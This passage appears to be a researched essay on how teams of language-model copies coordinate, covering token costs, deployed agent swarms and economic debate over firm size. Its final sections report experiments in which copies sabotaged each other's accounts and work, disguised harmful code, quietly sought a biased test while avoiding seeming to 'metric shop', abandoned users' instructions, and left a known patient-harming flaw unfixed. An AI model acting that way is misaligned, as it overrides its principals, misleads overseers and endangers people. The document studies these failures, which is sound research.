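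The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 per cent. For copies of GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, while copies with all the facts from the start reached 73.3 per cent. Discussion thus closed about 54 per cent of the gap between starting accuracy and accuracy with all the facts for people, but only 31 per cent for the copies.

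The copies could use a fact once somebody mentioned it. They struggled mainly because they did not ask what information the others had, and nobody had told them that their information differed. Simple rules for the discussion improved the results substantially.

*PACE* shows how much such a split can reduce accuracy and increase token use. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each saw four shared clues that pointed to the wrong option and two of six private clues that pointed to the right one. After a debate that used 23,604 tokens, they were right 18.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing among the four options. One copy that read all the clues was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many. All five copies mentioned all their private clues in only 6 per cent of cases.

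Copies of a language model can often put all their text into one context, whereas people cannot put everything they know into one head. When the text fits and one copy can use it well, giving it all to that copy may be more efficient than having several copies communicate.

### Matching choices without a message

Copies may be able to settle some matters without communicating. Two managers choosing between screw threads A and B could make the same choice if both reasoned the same way from the same drawings. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that could play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. While improving a program, a model could test it only by pairing it with a copy of the same program. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

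In Yokai, a cooperative card game, programs trained by a standard trial-and-error method scored 7.5 with partners from the same run but only 1.6 with partners from other runs, because the programs in each run had learned their own arbitrary habits. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 with partners from the same run and 7.3 with partners from other runs, and those written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.0 with both. But in one version of a kitchen game, the score of programs written by Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120 when they played with partners from other runs.

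Identical weights do not fully explain this success, since programs written by models from different families also worked well together. Ability seems to matter more. An earlier study by Hayler and colleagues found that older models, such as GPT-5.2, matched poorly even in simple games. The instructions also told the models to prepare for unknown partners, which gave them a reason to avoid arbitrary habits.

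Such matching could save the plants the work of agreeing on a thread when the choice doesn't depend on local information. The part plant would still have to learn which product model customers had ordered that morning.

### Sending internal states instead of text

While a model works, it represents the text as a large set of numbers, called its internal state. A copy could send some of these numbers to another copy instead of writing a message. Copies with the same weights are well suited to this because the numbers have the same meaning in both. Kim and colleagues suggest that sharing internal states could avoid some of the cost and delay of writing everything out as text, but they did not test this.

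Sending numbers instead of words would save the sender from writing the message and the receiver from processing it again. It might also prevent some misunderstandings, since a short message omits much of what the sender has worked out. But the sender would still have to decide what to send, and a copy that does not realise its clue is unusual has no more reason to send it as numbers than as words.

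One copy could send another all its internal states, but these take up far more space than text. Suppose a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each in every layer for every token. A document of 1,000 tokens then takes up about 4 kilobytes as text and 328 megabytes as internal states. Sending the states makes sense only where moving that much data is cheaper than having the second copy read the document, as it may be between neighbouring machines in one data centre. Fast connections could therefore be a reason to run copies close together, but the machines need not have the same owner.

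### One copy checking another

Prat's results on uniform teams suggest that copies should be good at matching each other's actions but poor at catching each other's mistakes. Tran and Kiela's data allow a rough estimate of this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working alone, answered 786 of 1,175 questions incorrectly. A sequential team of copies of the same model answered 29 per cent of all the questions correctly, but only 72 (9 per cent) of those 786. If the errors had been independent, the team would have answered about 225 of the 786 correctly.

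Some questions are hard for any model, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. The team also got 124 questions wrong that the single copy had answered correctly, so always trusting the second answer would have done more harm than good. But when both were wrong, their answers tended to differ. Disagreement between copies can therefore be a useful warning of error, even when neither is right.

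Discussion can remove the disagreement between copies that signals a possible error. In the *PACE* experiment with exam questions, five debating copies ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for five copies that answered separately.

The paper includes a simple model of how this happens. In each round, a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the copies is right, the expected change in one round is

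(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative when p is greater than a/(a + b). Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. A group that starts at 50 per cent rises to 55 per cent after one round, but a group that starts at 80 per cent falls to 76. Both eventually approach 67 per cent. The model assumes that the two probabilities stay the same however many copies are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Using different models, the obvious remedy, has helped little so far. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two small models, the correlation between their correct answers fell by 0.175, but voting became only 0.3 percentage points more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised teams of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model. Prat's case for variety assumes that the members are equally good, which was not true of these teams.

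Having copies check each other's work still has some value. In Kim and colleagues' study, designs that did this reduced factual errors by 22.7 per cent on average, and by 31.4 per cent on the finance tasks, where a checker could compare figures. A tool that runs a program and reports whether it works can help more, because it adds information that no copy had, but a single copy can use the same tool.

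### Which losses better training could reduce

Training can't give a copy access to what is in another copy's context. In the hidden-profile tasks, the copies have to share their private clues, and writing and reading them takes tokens. This transaction cost would remain even for perfect teammates. Better training could bring a team closer to the minimum number of tokens by teaching copies to ask what others know and to leave out what everyone has already read.

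Better models could ease some of the limits on processing. A better model may need fewer tokens to reach an answer, or make good use of a longer text, so that one copy can do work that used to require several. But five copies still can't speed up a job in which every step depends on the one before, and each added copy still has to do its own reading. Tran and Kiela's 70 per cent damage and Kim and colleagues' 45 per cent threshold apply to particular models, and both figures could change.

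Most of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined look like poor teamwork, the kind of loss that training should reduce most. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the researchers said that models will have to learn collaboration in training and that better instructions alone will not be enough. *CoRe-Code* (2026) offers some early evidence that this can work. With all three small models tested, a team's measured gain from collaboration rose as the copy that planned the work was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

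General improvements in ability may help too, as the card-game results suggest, but they do not guarantee good teamwork. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, models were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. For models that lacked the skill to cooperate, explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled performance. Several capable models instead withheld information, and small rewards for sharing improved their results. A copy that needs a reward to share may not have the same goal as the group, so this loss could come from conflict rather than poor coordination.

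## Deployed systems built from copies

Companies also use teams of copies of one model for practical work, such as writing software or doing web research for customers. They pay for every token, so their published reports give some idea of what coordination costs outside controlled experiments. But companies choose which projects to publish, and they seldom run a single copy on the same budget for comparison. Many of the projects also had an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, and teams that rely on one may do worse on work that only a person can judge.

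### Dividing up the reading

In Anthropic's Claude Research, a lead copy of Claude assigns searches to other copies, which work at the same time. According to company figures cited in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the team did 90.2 per cent better than a single copy of Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's own test, and working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. But the team used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single copy, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing up the work from the benefit of reading and thinking more. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens, but doubts that one copy could have used them well in a single context.

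Anthropic wrote detailed instructions for the system, with separate roles for searching and for adding citations. The instructions also specify how many other copies the lead copy should start. Without such limits or better training, a lead copy may start 50 others for a simple task. If each reads 2,000 tokens of instructions, they use 100,000 tokens before any search begins.

Dividing up the reading can also save tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the lead copy in its Kimi K2.5 system to create specialised helpers and run them in parallel. *The swarm that designs itself* describes an open-source imitation that Doubleword used to look for security flaws in 512 files of code, about 2.4 million tokens. The lead copy and its helpers used 5.6 million tokens and cost about $6.70. Doubleword also tried a single copy of Claude Opus, which used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 per cent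 of the code. Doubleword projected that the whole job would take about 300 million tokens and cost at least $300.

The single copy used so many tokens because it processed its whole transcript again at every step. A copy that reads four 1,000-token files one after another processes 1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000, then 4,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total. Four copies that read one file each process 4,000 in total. With n files of equal length, the single copy processes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as n copies that read one file each.

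Doubleword's comparison has weaknesses. It used two different models, most of the single copy's figure is a projection, and Doubleword sells access to the cheaper model. The helpers also read separate files and did not report everything they found to the lead copy, so the team could miss a flaw that arose only from how two files worked together, even though helpers had read both.

A larger team can fail for more ordinary reasons. The developer behind the site tysonchan.pages.dev ran 100 Claude processes at once on a laptop. Every copy began by reading the same notes and code. Together they used 700 million tokens and made 7,890 tool calls, but only 32 commits (saved changes to a program). The laptop failed first, leaving 81 files with unsaved changes.

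### Rebuilding a database

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compares an old and a new version of the company's system. In the new one, planners only split the job into pieces and workers only carry them out, so neither fills its context with details that only the other needs. Lin suspects that this separation helps more than working in parallel.

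With Grok 4.5 in every role, coordination failed first in the old system. In the just under two hours before Cursor paused the run, the team made 68,000 commits and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when copies make clashing changes to the same file. One file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 copies. The team also produced three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries.

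The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80 per cent of a set of tests withheld from the copies. It made commits at about one-seventieth of the old rate, so part of the fall in conflicts came from making fewer changes.

With GPT-5.5 in every role, the job cost $10,565. Workers accounted for $9,373 of that, which leaves about 11 per cent for planning. Coordination may have cost more than planning did, because workers also had to read instructions and deal with conflicts. It may also have cost less, because planners made some design decisions that anyone building a database would have to make.

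The cheapest team cost $1,339. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did the planning and Cursor's Composer 2.5 did the rest, with the workers costing only $411. These were not copies of one model, but the result bears on ownership because a planner from one company could direct workers from another without a merger. Replacing Opus with Fable 5 made the planning slightly cheaper but the whole job more expensive, because the workers used several times as many tokens. Perhaps the shorter plans left them more to work out.

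Lin compares the old and new systems using the same models and the same time limit, a better control than most builders provide. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which changes helped. The company also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded the results only informally, so it is unclear whether one copy could have done as well for less. Cursor had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol too, but left it out after its runs got out of control. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on a personal website, adds that Cursor was testing its own product on a single task with unusually good tests.

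### Ten thousand copies and one proof

The largest team of copies with a first-hand account worked on a mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model proved that a smooth flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

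OpenAI's staff divided the copies into groups, and each copy could write only to others in its own group. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, while others looked for a breakdown. Meanwhile, nearly 100 copies solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. Staff then moved copies from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help.

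Separate groups are less likely to settle on the same mistaken approach. Variety is useful when one success is enough, as Prat found for teams whose members' actions are substitutes. OpenAI switched the copies to a further-trained version of the model during the work, so they were not identical throughout.

The proof took 88 hours. The copies sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, took another 17 hours.

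The copies may have used far more tokens reading messages than writing them. If a typical message had 500 tokens, messages made up about 1 per cent of the copies' total output. If ten copies read each message, they read 13.5 billion tokens. If all 10,000 had read every message, they would have read about 13.5 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times their total output. OpenAI does not report how many copies read each message.

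OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted that week would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. Nobody tested one copy or 100 copies with the same budget, so the proof does not show that the job needed 10,000 copies.

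### Buying speed

The philosopher Toby Ord used curves that OpenAI published for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents to estimate how total token use grows with team size. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reports his estimate for a security test called SEC-Bench Pro. To reach the same score, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and sixteen needed about twice as many as four.

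Each of the four agents therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and each of the sixteen used about a quarter. If all the agents work in parallel at the same speed, four finish in half the time and sixteen in a quarter. On these figures, a team of N agents uses √N times as many tokens as a single agent and finishes in 1/√N of the time.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of waiting. If one agent would use tokens worth C, and waiting for it would cost D, the total cost with N agents is

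C√N + D/√N

which is lowest when N = D/C. Suppose one agent uses £100 of tokens and takes eight hours, and each hour of waiting costs £50:

| Agents | Hours | Tokens | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | £100 | £400 | £500 |
| 4 | 4 | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| 16 | 2 | £400 | £100 | £500 |

Four agents are the best choice here. If waiting cost nothing, it would be best to use one.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's broader estimate that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. The square-root rule is near the bottom of this range, since √10 is about 3.2. At the top of the range, four agents would need about 1.5 times as many tokens in total as one agent to get the same result, and sixteen would need about 2.3 times as many.

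Only some of the extra tokens are transaction costs. Agents use some for messages, but they waste others when they unknowingly try the same idea, which is a loss from poor coordination. Ord's estimate combines the two.

It may also favour the single agent on long jobs. In an online comment, Ord notes that members of a team see only compressed summaries of each other's thinking, and that the available curves already include this disadvantage. But an agent working alone also has to summarise its own earlier thinking once it fills its context, at a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual curves stop before that point, so they leave out the longer jobs on which both the team and the single agent rely on summaries.

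If the square-root rule held for 10,000 agents, one copy could have found the Navier–Stokes proof with a hundredth of the tokens, but it would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year. It would have used 1.3 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 1,300 times, so the curves are weak evidence of whether it could have succeeded at all. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues from the existing data that more agents mainly add speed and help much less with harder problems, while accepting that the data are thin.

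### What the builders added

The builders dealt with coordination problems in similar ways:

| Device | Cost or loss that it reduces | Closest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Copies doing the same job twice, or each having to keep the whole plan in its context | Manager |
| Lock on a task or file | Copies changing the same thing at once | Sign-out sheet |
| Shared design documents | Decisions that contradict each other | Company standards |
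| Shared notes | Learning the same lesson again | Staff handbook |
| Summaries | Reading everything that others have written | Report to a manager |
| Separate copy that resolves conflicts | Two copies each having to learn what the other is doing | Mediator |
| Reviewer | Mistakes that spread into later work | Inspector |
| Automatic tests | Checking other copies' claims by hand | Gauge on a production line |

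Each device has its own drawback. A lock makes other copies wait, and Lin found the locks in ordinary programming tools unworkable for hundreds of copies at once. Shared notes can grow until reading them takes longer than relearning their lessons, so Cursor limited their length. Summaries leave out information, which matters in the multi-agent mode described in OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6. There, a primary agent delegates tasks and combines what the other agents send back, so its final answer can draw only on what they included.

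Cursor's planners sometimes kept undoing each other's changes to the same files. Lin blames this apparent conflict of interest on "two pictures of reality" and says that better tools for merging changes cannot fix such a disagreement. Cursor instead had planners record their decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent combined any documents that contradicted each other. Workers tended to overwrite another worker's change or abandon their own because they were bad at taking in what the other had been doing. But each worker's instructions covered only its own piece of the job, so some of this behaviour could reflect a narrower goal than the team's.

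Nearly all these devices resemble management. Copies do not bid for tasks or pay each other for help in any of these accounts. But one of Cursor's methods shares an advantage with prices, because copies learn that they need to adapt without anyone having to work out whom to tell, much like Hayek's users of tin. If a worker makes a worthwhile change to a central part of the program, everything that relied on the old version stops compiling. Each affected copy then finds a comment explaining the change and adjusts its own piece. However, the compile failure does not show how much the change is worth to anyone, as a price can.

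Lin compares the tiers of planners and workers to Coase's account of firms, in which, Lin says, coordination costs grow faster than the work itself. But Coase asked when direction would be cheaper than using prices. Cursor's experiment only compared two ways of directing copies within one company, and neither used prices.

### Contextual transaction cost

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes a single measure for such costs. Contextual transaction cost is the cost of making what one agent knows about a task usable by another. For each event in a team's log, it is

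w₁T + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

T stands for tokens and delay, H for handing work from one agent to another, C for information lost in summaries, D for drift in meaning, V for checking, and G for governance, such as controlling permissions. The weights w₁ to w₆ set how much each item counts, and the team's total is the sum over all events.

The measure is useful as a checklist, and none of its first five items requires a conflict of interest. But it adds the resources a team uses (tokens and checking) to the damage that remains when the team uses too little of them (lost detail and drift). A team that writes longer messages to avoid misunderstandings could score better or worse depending on the weights, and the paper does not give the weights behind its figures.

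Liu tested four arrangements on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and summaries of research. These are the averages for three commercial models, with 12 runs of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Quality | Contextual transaction cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 92.0 | 0.9 | 81.4 |
| Agents working in sequence | 89.0 | 8.6 | 39.9 |
| Agents with a shared memory | 94.1 | 9.8 | 45.1 |
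| Arrangement chosen for each task | 92.6 | 7.0 | 53.6 |

The shared memory gave slightly better answers, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. Efficiency differed widely and fell as contextual transaction cost rose, but largely because of how Liu defines efficiency. It is quality times the success rate, divided by one plus a multiple of cost, and cost includes contextual transaction cost. Working backwards from the averages gives a cost term between 0.10 and 0.14 times contextual transaction cost in all four arrangements.

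Liu also simulated 8,000 invented tasks, in which the shared memory and an arrangement that adapted to each task did best. A market-like arrangement was about as efficient as one agent (12.83 versus 12.80). These results depend on what the simulation assumes about each arrangement.

The measure is hard to apply to Cursor's two runs with Grok 4.5. Conflicts fell from more than 70,000 to fewer than 1,000, which suggests fewer handovers that created extra work. The number of major components fell from 54 to nine, and the new run did not produce the duplicate SQL packages, which suggests less drift. But the new system also relied on several kinds of review, so checking may have taken more work. If it carried out 5,000 extra reviews and avoided 69,000 conflicts, it would have the lower total unless one review counted for more than 13.8 conflicts. Lin thinks review takes much less work than the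 work it checks, so the new system probably does better, but nobody can calculate by how much without the weights and a count of reviews.

### Finding out who can do what

Sunehag's paper is about how much work it takes to set up an organisation. In one example, two identical programs each receive a 0 or a 1 and together have to report whether the digits differ. A single program that receives both digits needs five operations. Two programs need 13 if they have fixed roles, with one sending its digit and the other reporting the answer. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18.

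The two programs must differ somehow to settle who does what, since otherwise they would both make the same choice. They can use the first task on which their digits differ. This adds three operations to that task and saves five on every later one. Even with fixed roles, the pair needs eight more operations than a single process, although both programs work towards the same answer.

Setting up roles can take far more work when workers differ in what they can do. Suppose there are n workers and n roles, and each role suits exactly one worker. The only way to find out who suits a role is to try someone in it. In the worst case the first role takes n − 1 trials, because once all but one worker have failed, the last must be suitable. The next role takes n − 2, and so on, which adds up to

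n(n − 1)/2

trials. Sunehag proves that no fixed procedure can guarantee fewer. Four workers may need six trials, ten may need 45 and 100 may need 4,950. Once the team has recorded the answer, it can fill any role straight away.

If k workers leave and their replacements fit the empty roles in an unknown order, the team may need another k(k − 1)/2 trials. Replacing ten workers at once can therefore take 45 trials, while replacing them one at a time takes none, since only one role is empty each time. A team can also wait until it needs a role before looking for someone to fill it, which saves trials if it never needs some of the roles.

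Fresh copies of one model mostly avoid this search, because any of them can take any role if it receives the right instructions and tools. A team of different models may still need it, as may copies that have built up different contexts. For example, if a copy has spent a week on the part plant's machine logs, its replacement would have to read them too, though good notes would save some of that reading. The number of trials depends on how many workers change at once and on what the team has recorded, not on whether one company or several own the workers.

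## Whether copies share identical interests, and the forecast of very large firms

Teams of copies still have coordination costs, but several writers expect these to be small compared with the costs that copying would remove, and so forecast much larger firms. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Companies gain from size, for example by spreading fixed costs over more customers, but Dai thinks they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai argues that almost all of this cost would disappear if every worker were a copy of an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted.

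Dai means the costs "caused by value differences". *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists audits, principal-agent problems such as the founder's luxurious office, and trades that fail because buyers cannot trust sellers, all of which shared goals would remove. It also lists "suboptimal Nash equilibria in general", such as both plants staying with screw thread B, but these can persist even when everyone shares the same payoff.

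The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued earlier, in *Superintelligence*, that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a project run by such a system could avoid many agency problems and would have no disgruntled employees to leak its secrets. Carl Shulman had also written about organisations of emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Dai expects these organisations to stay smaller than firms of AGIs, because giving each task to the emulation that does it best would bring together emulations with different values, whereas copies of one AGI could each learn a speciality and probably keep the same values.

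*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel 2025) adds near-perfect communication. In Patel's sketch, copies of an AI chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its programs and answer every customer. They exchange internal states instead of words, so there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He suggests in a footnote that copies might do better to keep sending short messages, because a narrow channel forces the sender to pick out what matters. Many of Patel's workers are specialised versions of the central AI, and if their weights differ, they may not be able to read each other's internal states directly.

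*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and asks why AGIs would stay separate enough to trade at all. Commenters replied that one copy can paste its context into another only until the other's is full, and that copies that learn on the job by changing their weights may no longer be compatible. The essayist answered that summaries would usually be enough, since people become competent at most jobs within three years.

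Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also see reasons to expect larger firms. They think many of the obstacles that economists have blamed for limiting firms seem specific to humans. People can convey only so much by talking, and most dislike work, while designers could in principle give AI agents goals that leave no reason to shirk. A firm's agents also produce data as they work, which the firm can use to improve all of them at once. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling organisational costs can suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each operating in many industries.

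Hadfield and Koh say the forecast depends on whether AI agents resolve their incentive problems better than people do. They liken a designer's training reward to an incomplete contract, with gaps that leave nobody sure what the trained agent is trying to achieve.

### A plan too large to read

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument with Dai in the post's comments. Shah had worked in large companies and did not feel at odds with their goals, but each company's plan, if it had one, was "extremely large and complex" and hard to understand. Even willing workers might therefore have to work much as people do now, because telling everyone the whole plan would take too much effort.

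Suppose a company's plan is 100,000 tokens long and each of 10,000 copies reads it. They read a billion tokens in total. If the number of copies and the length of the plan both double, they read four billion. Total reading then grows faster than the number of workers, even though the copies don't disagree.

Dai's answer, which borrows from the economist Robin Hanson, is that each division could work like a separate company while a chief executive looked for occasional gains from coordinating them. If the company above split into ten equal divisions, and each copy read only its own division's tenth of the plan, the copies would read 100 million tokens in total instead of a billion. This arrangement is close to Williamson's selective intervention, and copies with one goal would have no reason to break the promises that policy depends on.

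Dai adds that the divisions could charge each other efficient prices instead of the prices that would earn each of them the most. Suppose the part plant makes parts for £20 each, the assembly plant has no other costs, and customers buy 100 − p products at a price of £p. If each plant maximises its own profit, the part plant charges £60. If it charges only what the part costs, both the plants together and their customers do better:

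| Pricing of parts | Price of a part | Price of the product | Products sold | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant maximises its own profit | £60 | £80 | 20 | £1,200 |
| The part plant charges its cost | £20 | £60 | 40 | £1,600 |

The extra £400 comes from the shared goal. Two companies whose owners had the same payoff would also trade parts at £20, so they would gain nothing by merging. But if one group of copies works for the part plant's shareholders and another for the assembly plant's, the price goes back to £60, even though all the copies have the same weights. Dai's forecast therefore depends on interests being shared within each firm but still conflicting between firms.

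Both sides conceded something. Shah became more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, mainly because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had looked for a list of the other factors Hanson had in mind and asked him for one, but found nothing. Team theory suggests several, including lost messages, slow reading and too many plans to compare. In later experiments, copies working in teams overlooked facts and undid each other's work even when no copy gained from it.

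They also agreed that the argument does not apply to a collection of AI services optimised for different tasks, since those services could have conflicting goals. They agreed less about politics. Shah expected the law to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and worried more about governments. Dai thought that countries that put their economies under one AGI might outcompete the rest. But he recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory.

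*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* disputes Dai's view that most coordination costs come from differences in values. People who make doilies, for example, know that buyers exist but still have to find them. The essay also argues that large-scale coordination problems become more common as long-distance communication gets cheaper. Easy communication between copies might likewise lead firms to attempt projects that need far more coordination.

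### A measure of success from outside

Patel does not expect one firm to take over the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. A thousand copies may agree that a new product will sell because they have all learned the same wrong lesson, and if customers don't buy it, the firm can learn of the mistake from its losses.

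Shah raised a similar objection to Hanson's divisions, although he guessed that the effect was small. The divisions of one company survive or fail together, so their survival doesn't show which of them do their work well, as it would for separate companies. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and the company could close one that lost money. Shah accepted this, but had been imagining only one division of each kind.

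A division's performance is harder to judge from its accounts when it sells only within the company. Suppose a press division spends £20 on each part it supplies to the company's assembly division. It makes a profit at an internal price of £25 and a loss at £15, although its work is the same. An outside supplier's offer of £17 would show that someone can make the part for less than £20, which people would want to know even if they agreed about everything.

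One company could make the comparison itself by running three competing press divisions, but if copies of one model ran all three, they might try the same methods. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 copies that started work at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their separate versions of a program. Hadfield and Koh warn that such similarity could spread a mistake through a whole economy. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. These are reasons to have different kinds of decision-maker, whether or not they have different owners.

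### One set of weights, several goals

Dai's copies all try to do what one person, say Anna, wants. Copying preserves this goal because "Anna" refers to the same person in every copy. A goal like "finish my task" would give each copy a different aim, because "my task" refers to a different task in each copy. Let U(o, i) be the value that copy i puts on outcome o. Copies with the same weights may have the same function U, but copies 1 and 2 have identical interests only if U(o, 1) and U(o, 2) rank all outcomes the same way.

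Suppose a company tells each of two copies to finish a different job. Each job needs two hours on a testing machine that is free for only three hours before the deadline. Job A is worth £900 to the company and job B £300. The copies would agree to finish A if both cared about the total value to the company, but if each cares only about its own job, they both want the machine. They would swap preferences if they swapped jobs, so the conflict comes from their instructions.

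This brings back costs that a shared goal would remove. The copy with ticket B has a reason to exaggerate the ticket's urgency, so someone has to check its claims. Copies may also care somewhat about each other's tickets. If the copy with ticket B values each pound of ticket A at w pounds, it gives up the machine when 900w > 300, which means w must exceed one third. If ticket B were worth £800, w would have to exceed 8/9, but keeping the machine would then cost the company only £100. Copies that nearly share a goal therefore disagree mostly about choices that make little difference to the company.

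Role instructions can have a similar effect. If one copy is told to keep costs down and another to protect quality, they may rank the same design differently. Having different principals matters even more, because a buyer and a seller may each use a copy of the same model to negotiate against the other. A copy that serves its principal faithfully will try to get a better price at the other copy's expense.

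Training can also create separate goals. If developers reward each copy for finishing its own tickets, it may learn to favour those tickets over others, and every new copy inherits this tendency through the shared weights. Rewarding the whole group causes a different problem. *AGIs as collectives* describes how one agent's attempt to learn a new skill may at first disrupt the others, which lowers the group's reward and trains the agent to stop. For example, a new way of labelling parts might lower a team's score from 80 to 70 in the first week, even if the score would reach 95 once the other copies had adapted.

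Finally, copies' goals can diverge as they work. A copy that has spent a month reading complaints about stopped presses may start to see its goal as keeping the presses running, while another that has read customers' complaints may put punctual delivery first. If asked, both might still say they wanted what was best for the company.

### Conflict, neglect and cheating

The clearest evidence of conflict comes from an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised harmful code as another copy's.

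The conflict was real, since the program could end up in only one language, but assuming hostility was a mistake. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never reached a settlement. Better judgement thus reduced the damage, though the instructions still conflicted.

Even a peaceful settlement could involve bargaining. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest to see which language ran the program best. The copy assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing copies then abandoned their users' instructions. Proposing and judging such tests resembles the costly manoeuvring that economists expect between firms with different interests.

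Other experiments gave all the copies one overall task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single copies with teams on ten consulting jobs and two programming jobs. In each job, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single copies. Single copies refused unethical jobs more often, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores on the consulting jobs.

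Copies with broad roles sometimes objected to a proposal, while those with narrow roles, such as financial projections, carried on without considering the ethics. Some copies ignored colleagues' objections and then stopped emailing those colleagues. The copies had the same weights and worked on the same proposal, yet they acted on different priorities. The ethics gap also varied by model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting jobs and one of the programming jobs but did not shrink on the other programming job. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with the two OpenAI models they tested.

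Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to meet both targets. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for programs built by a single copy. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

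The researchers had another copy of Claude read the transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, programs written by single copies caught 24 percentage points more cases than programs written by teams. Adjusting for whether anyone tested the program and noticed the harm reduced the difference to 17 points, and adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix the program reduced the difference to 4.

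So roughly 7 points of the gap seem to come from failing to look or notice, and 13 from leaving a known problem alone. The first failure is a mistake, while the second looks more like a difference in goals, as if copies cared more about their own part than about the patients. But a copy might also leave a problem alone because it wrongly expects another copy to deal with it. The transcripts are not enough to fully separate these explanations. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviour explained less of the gap.

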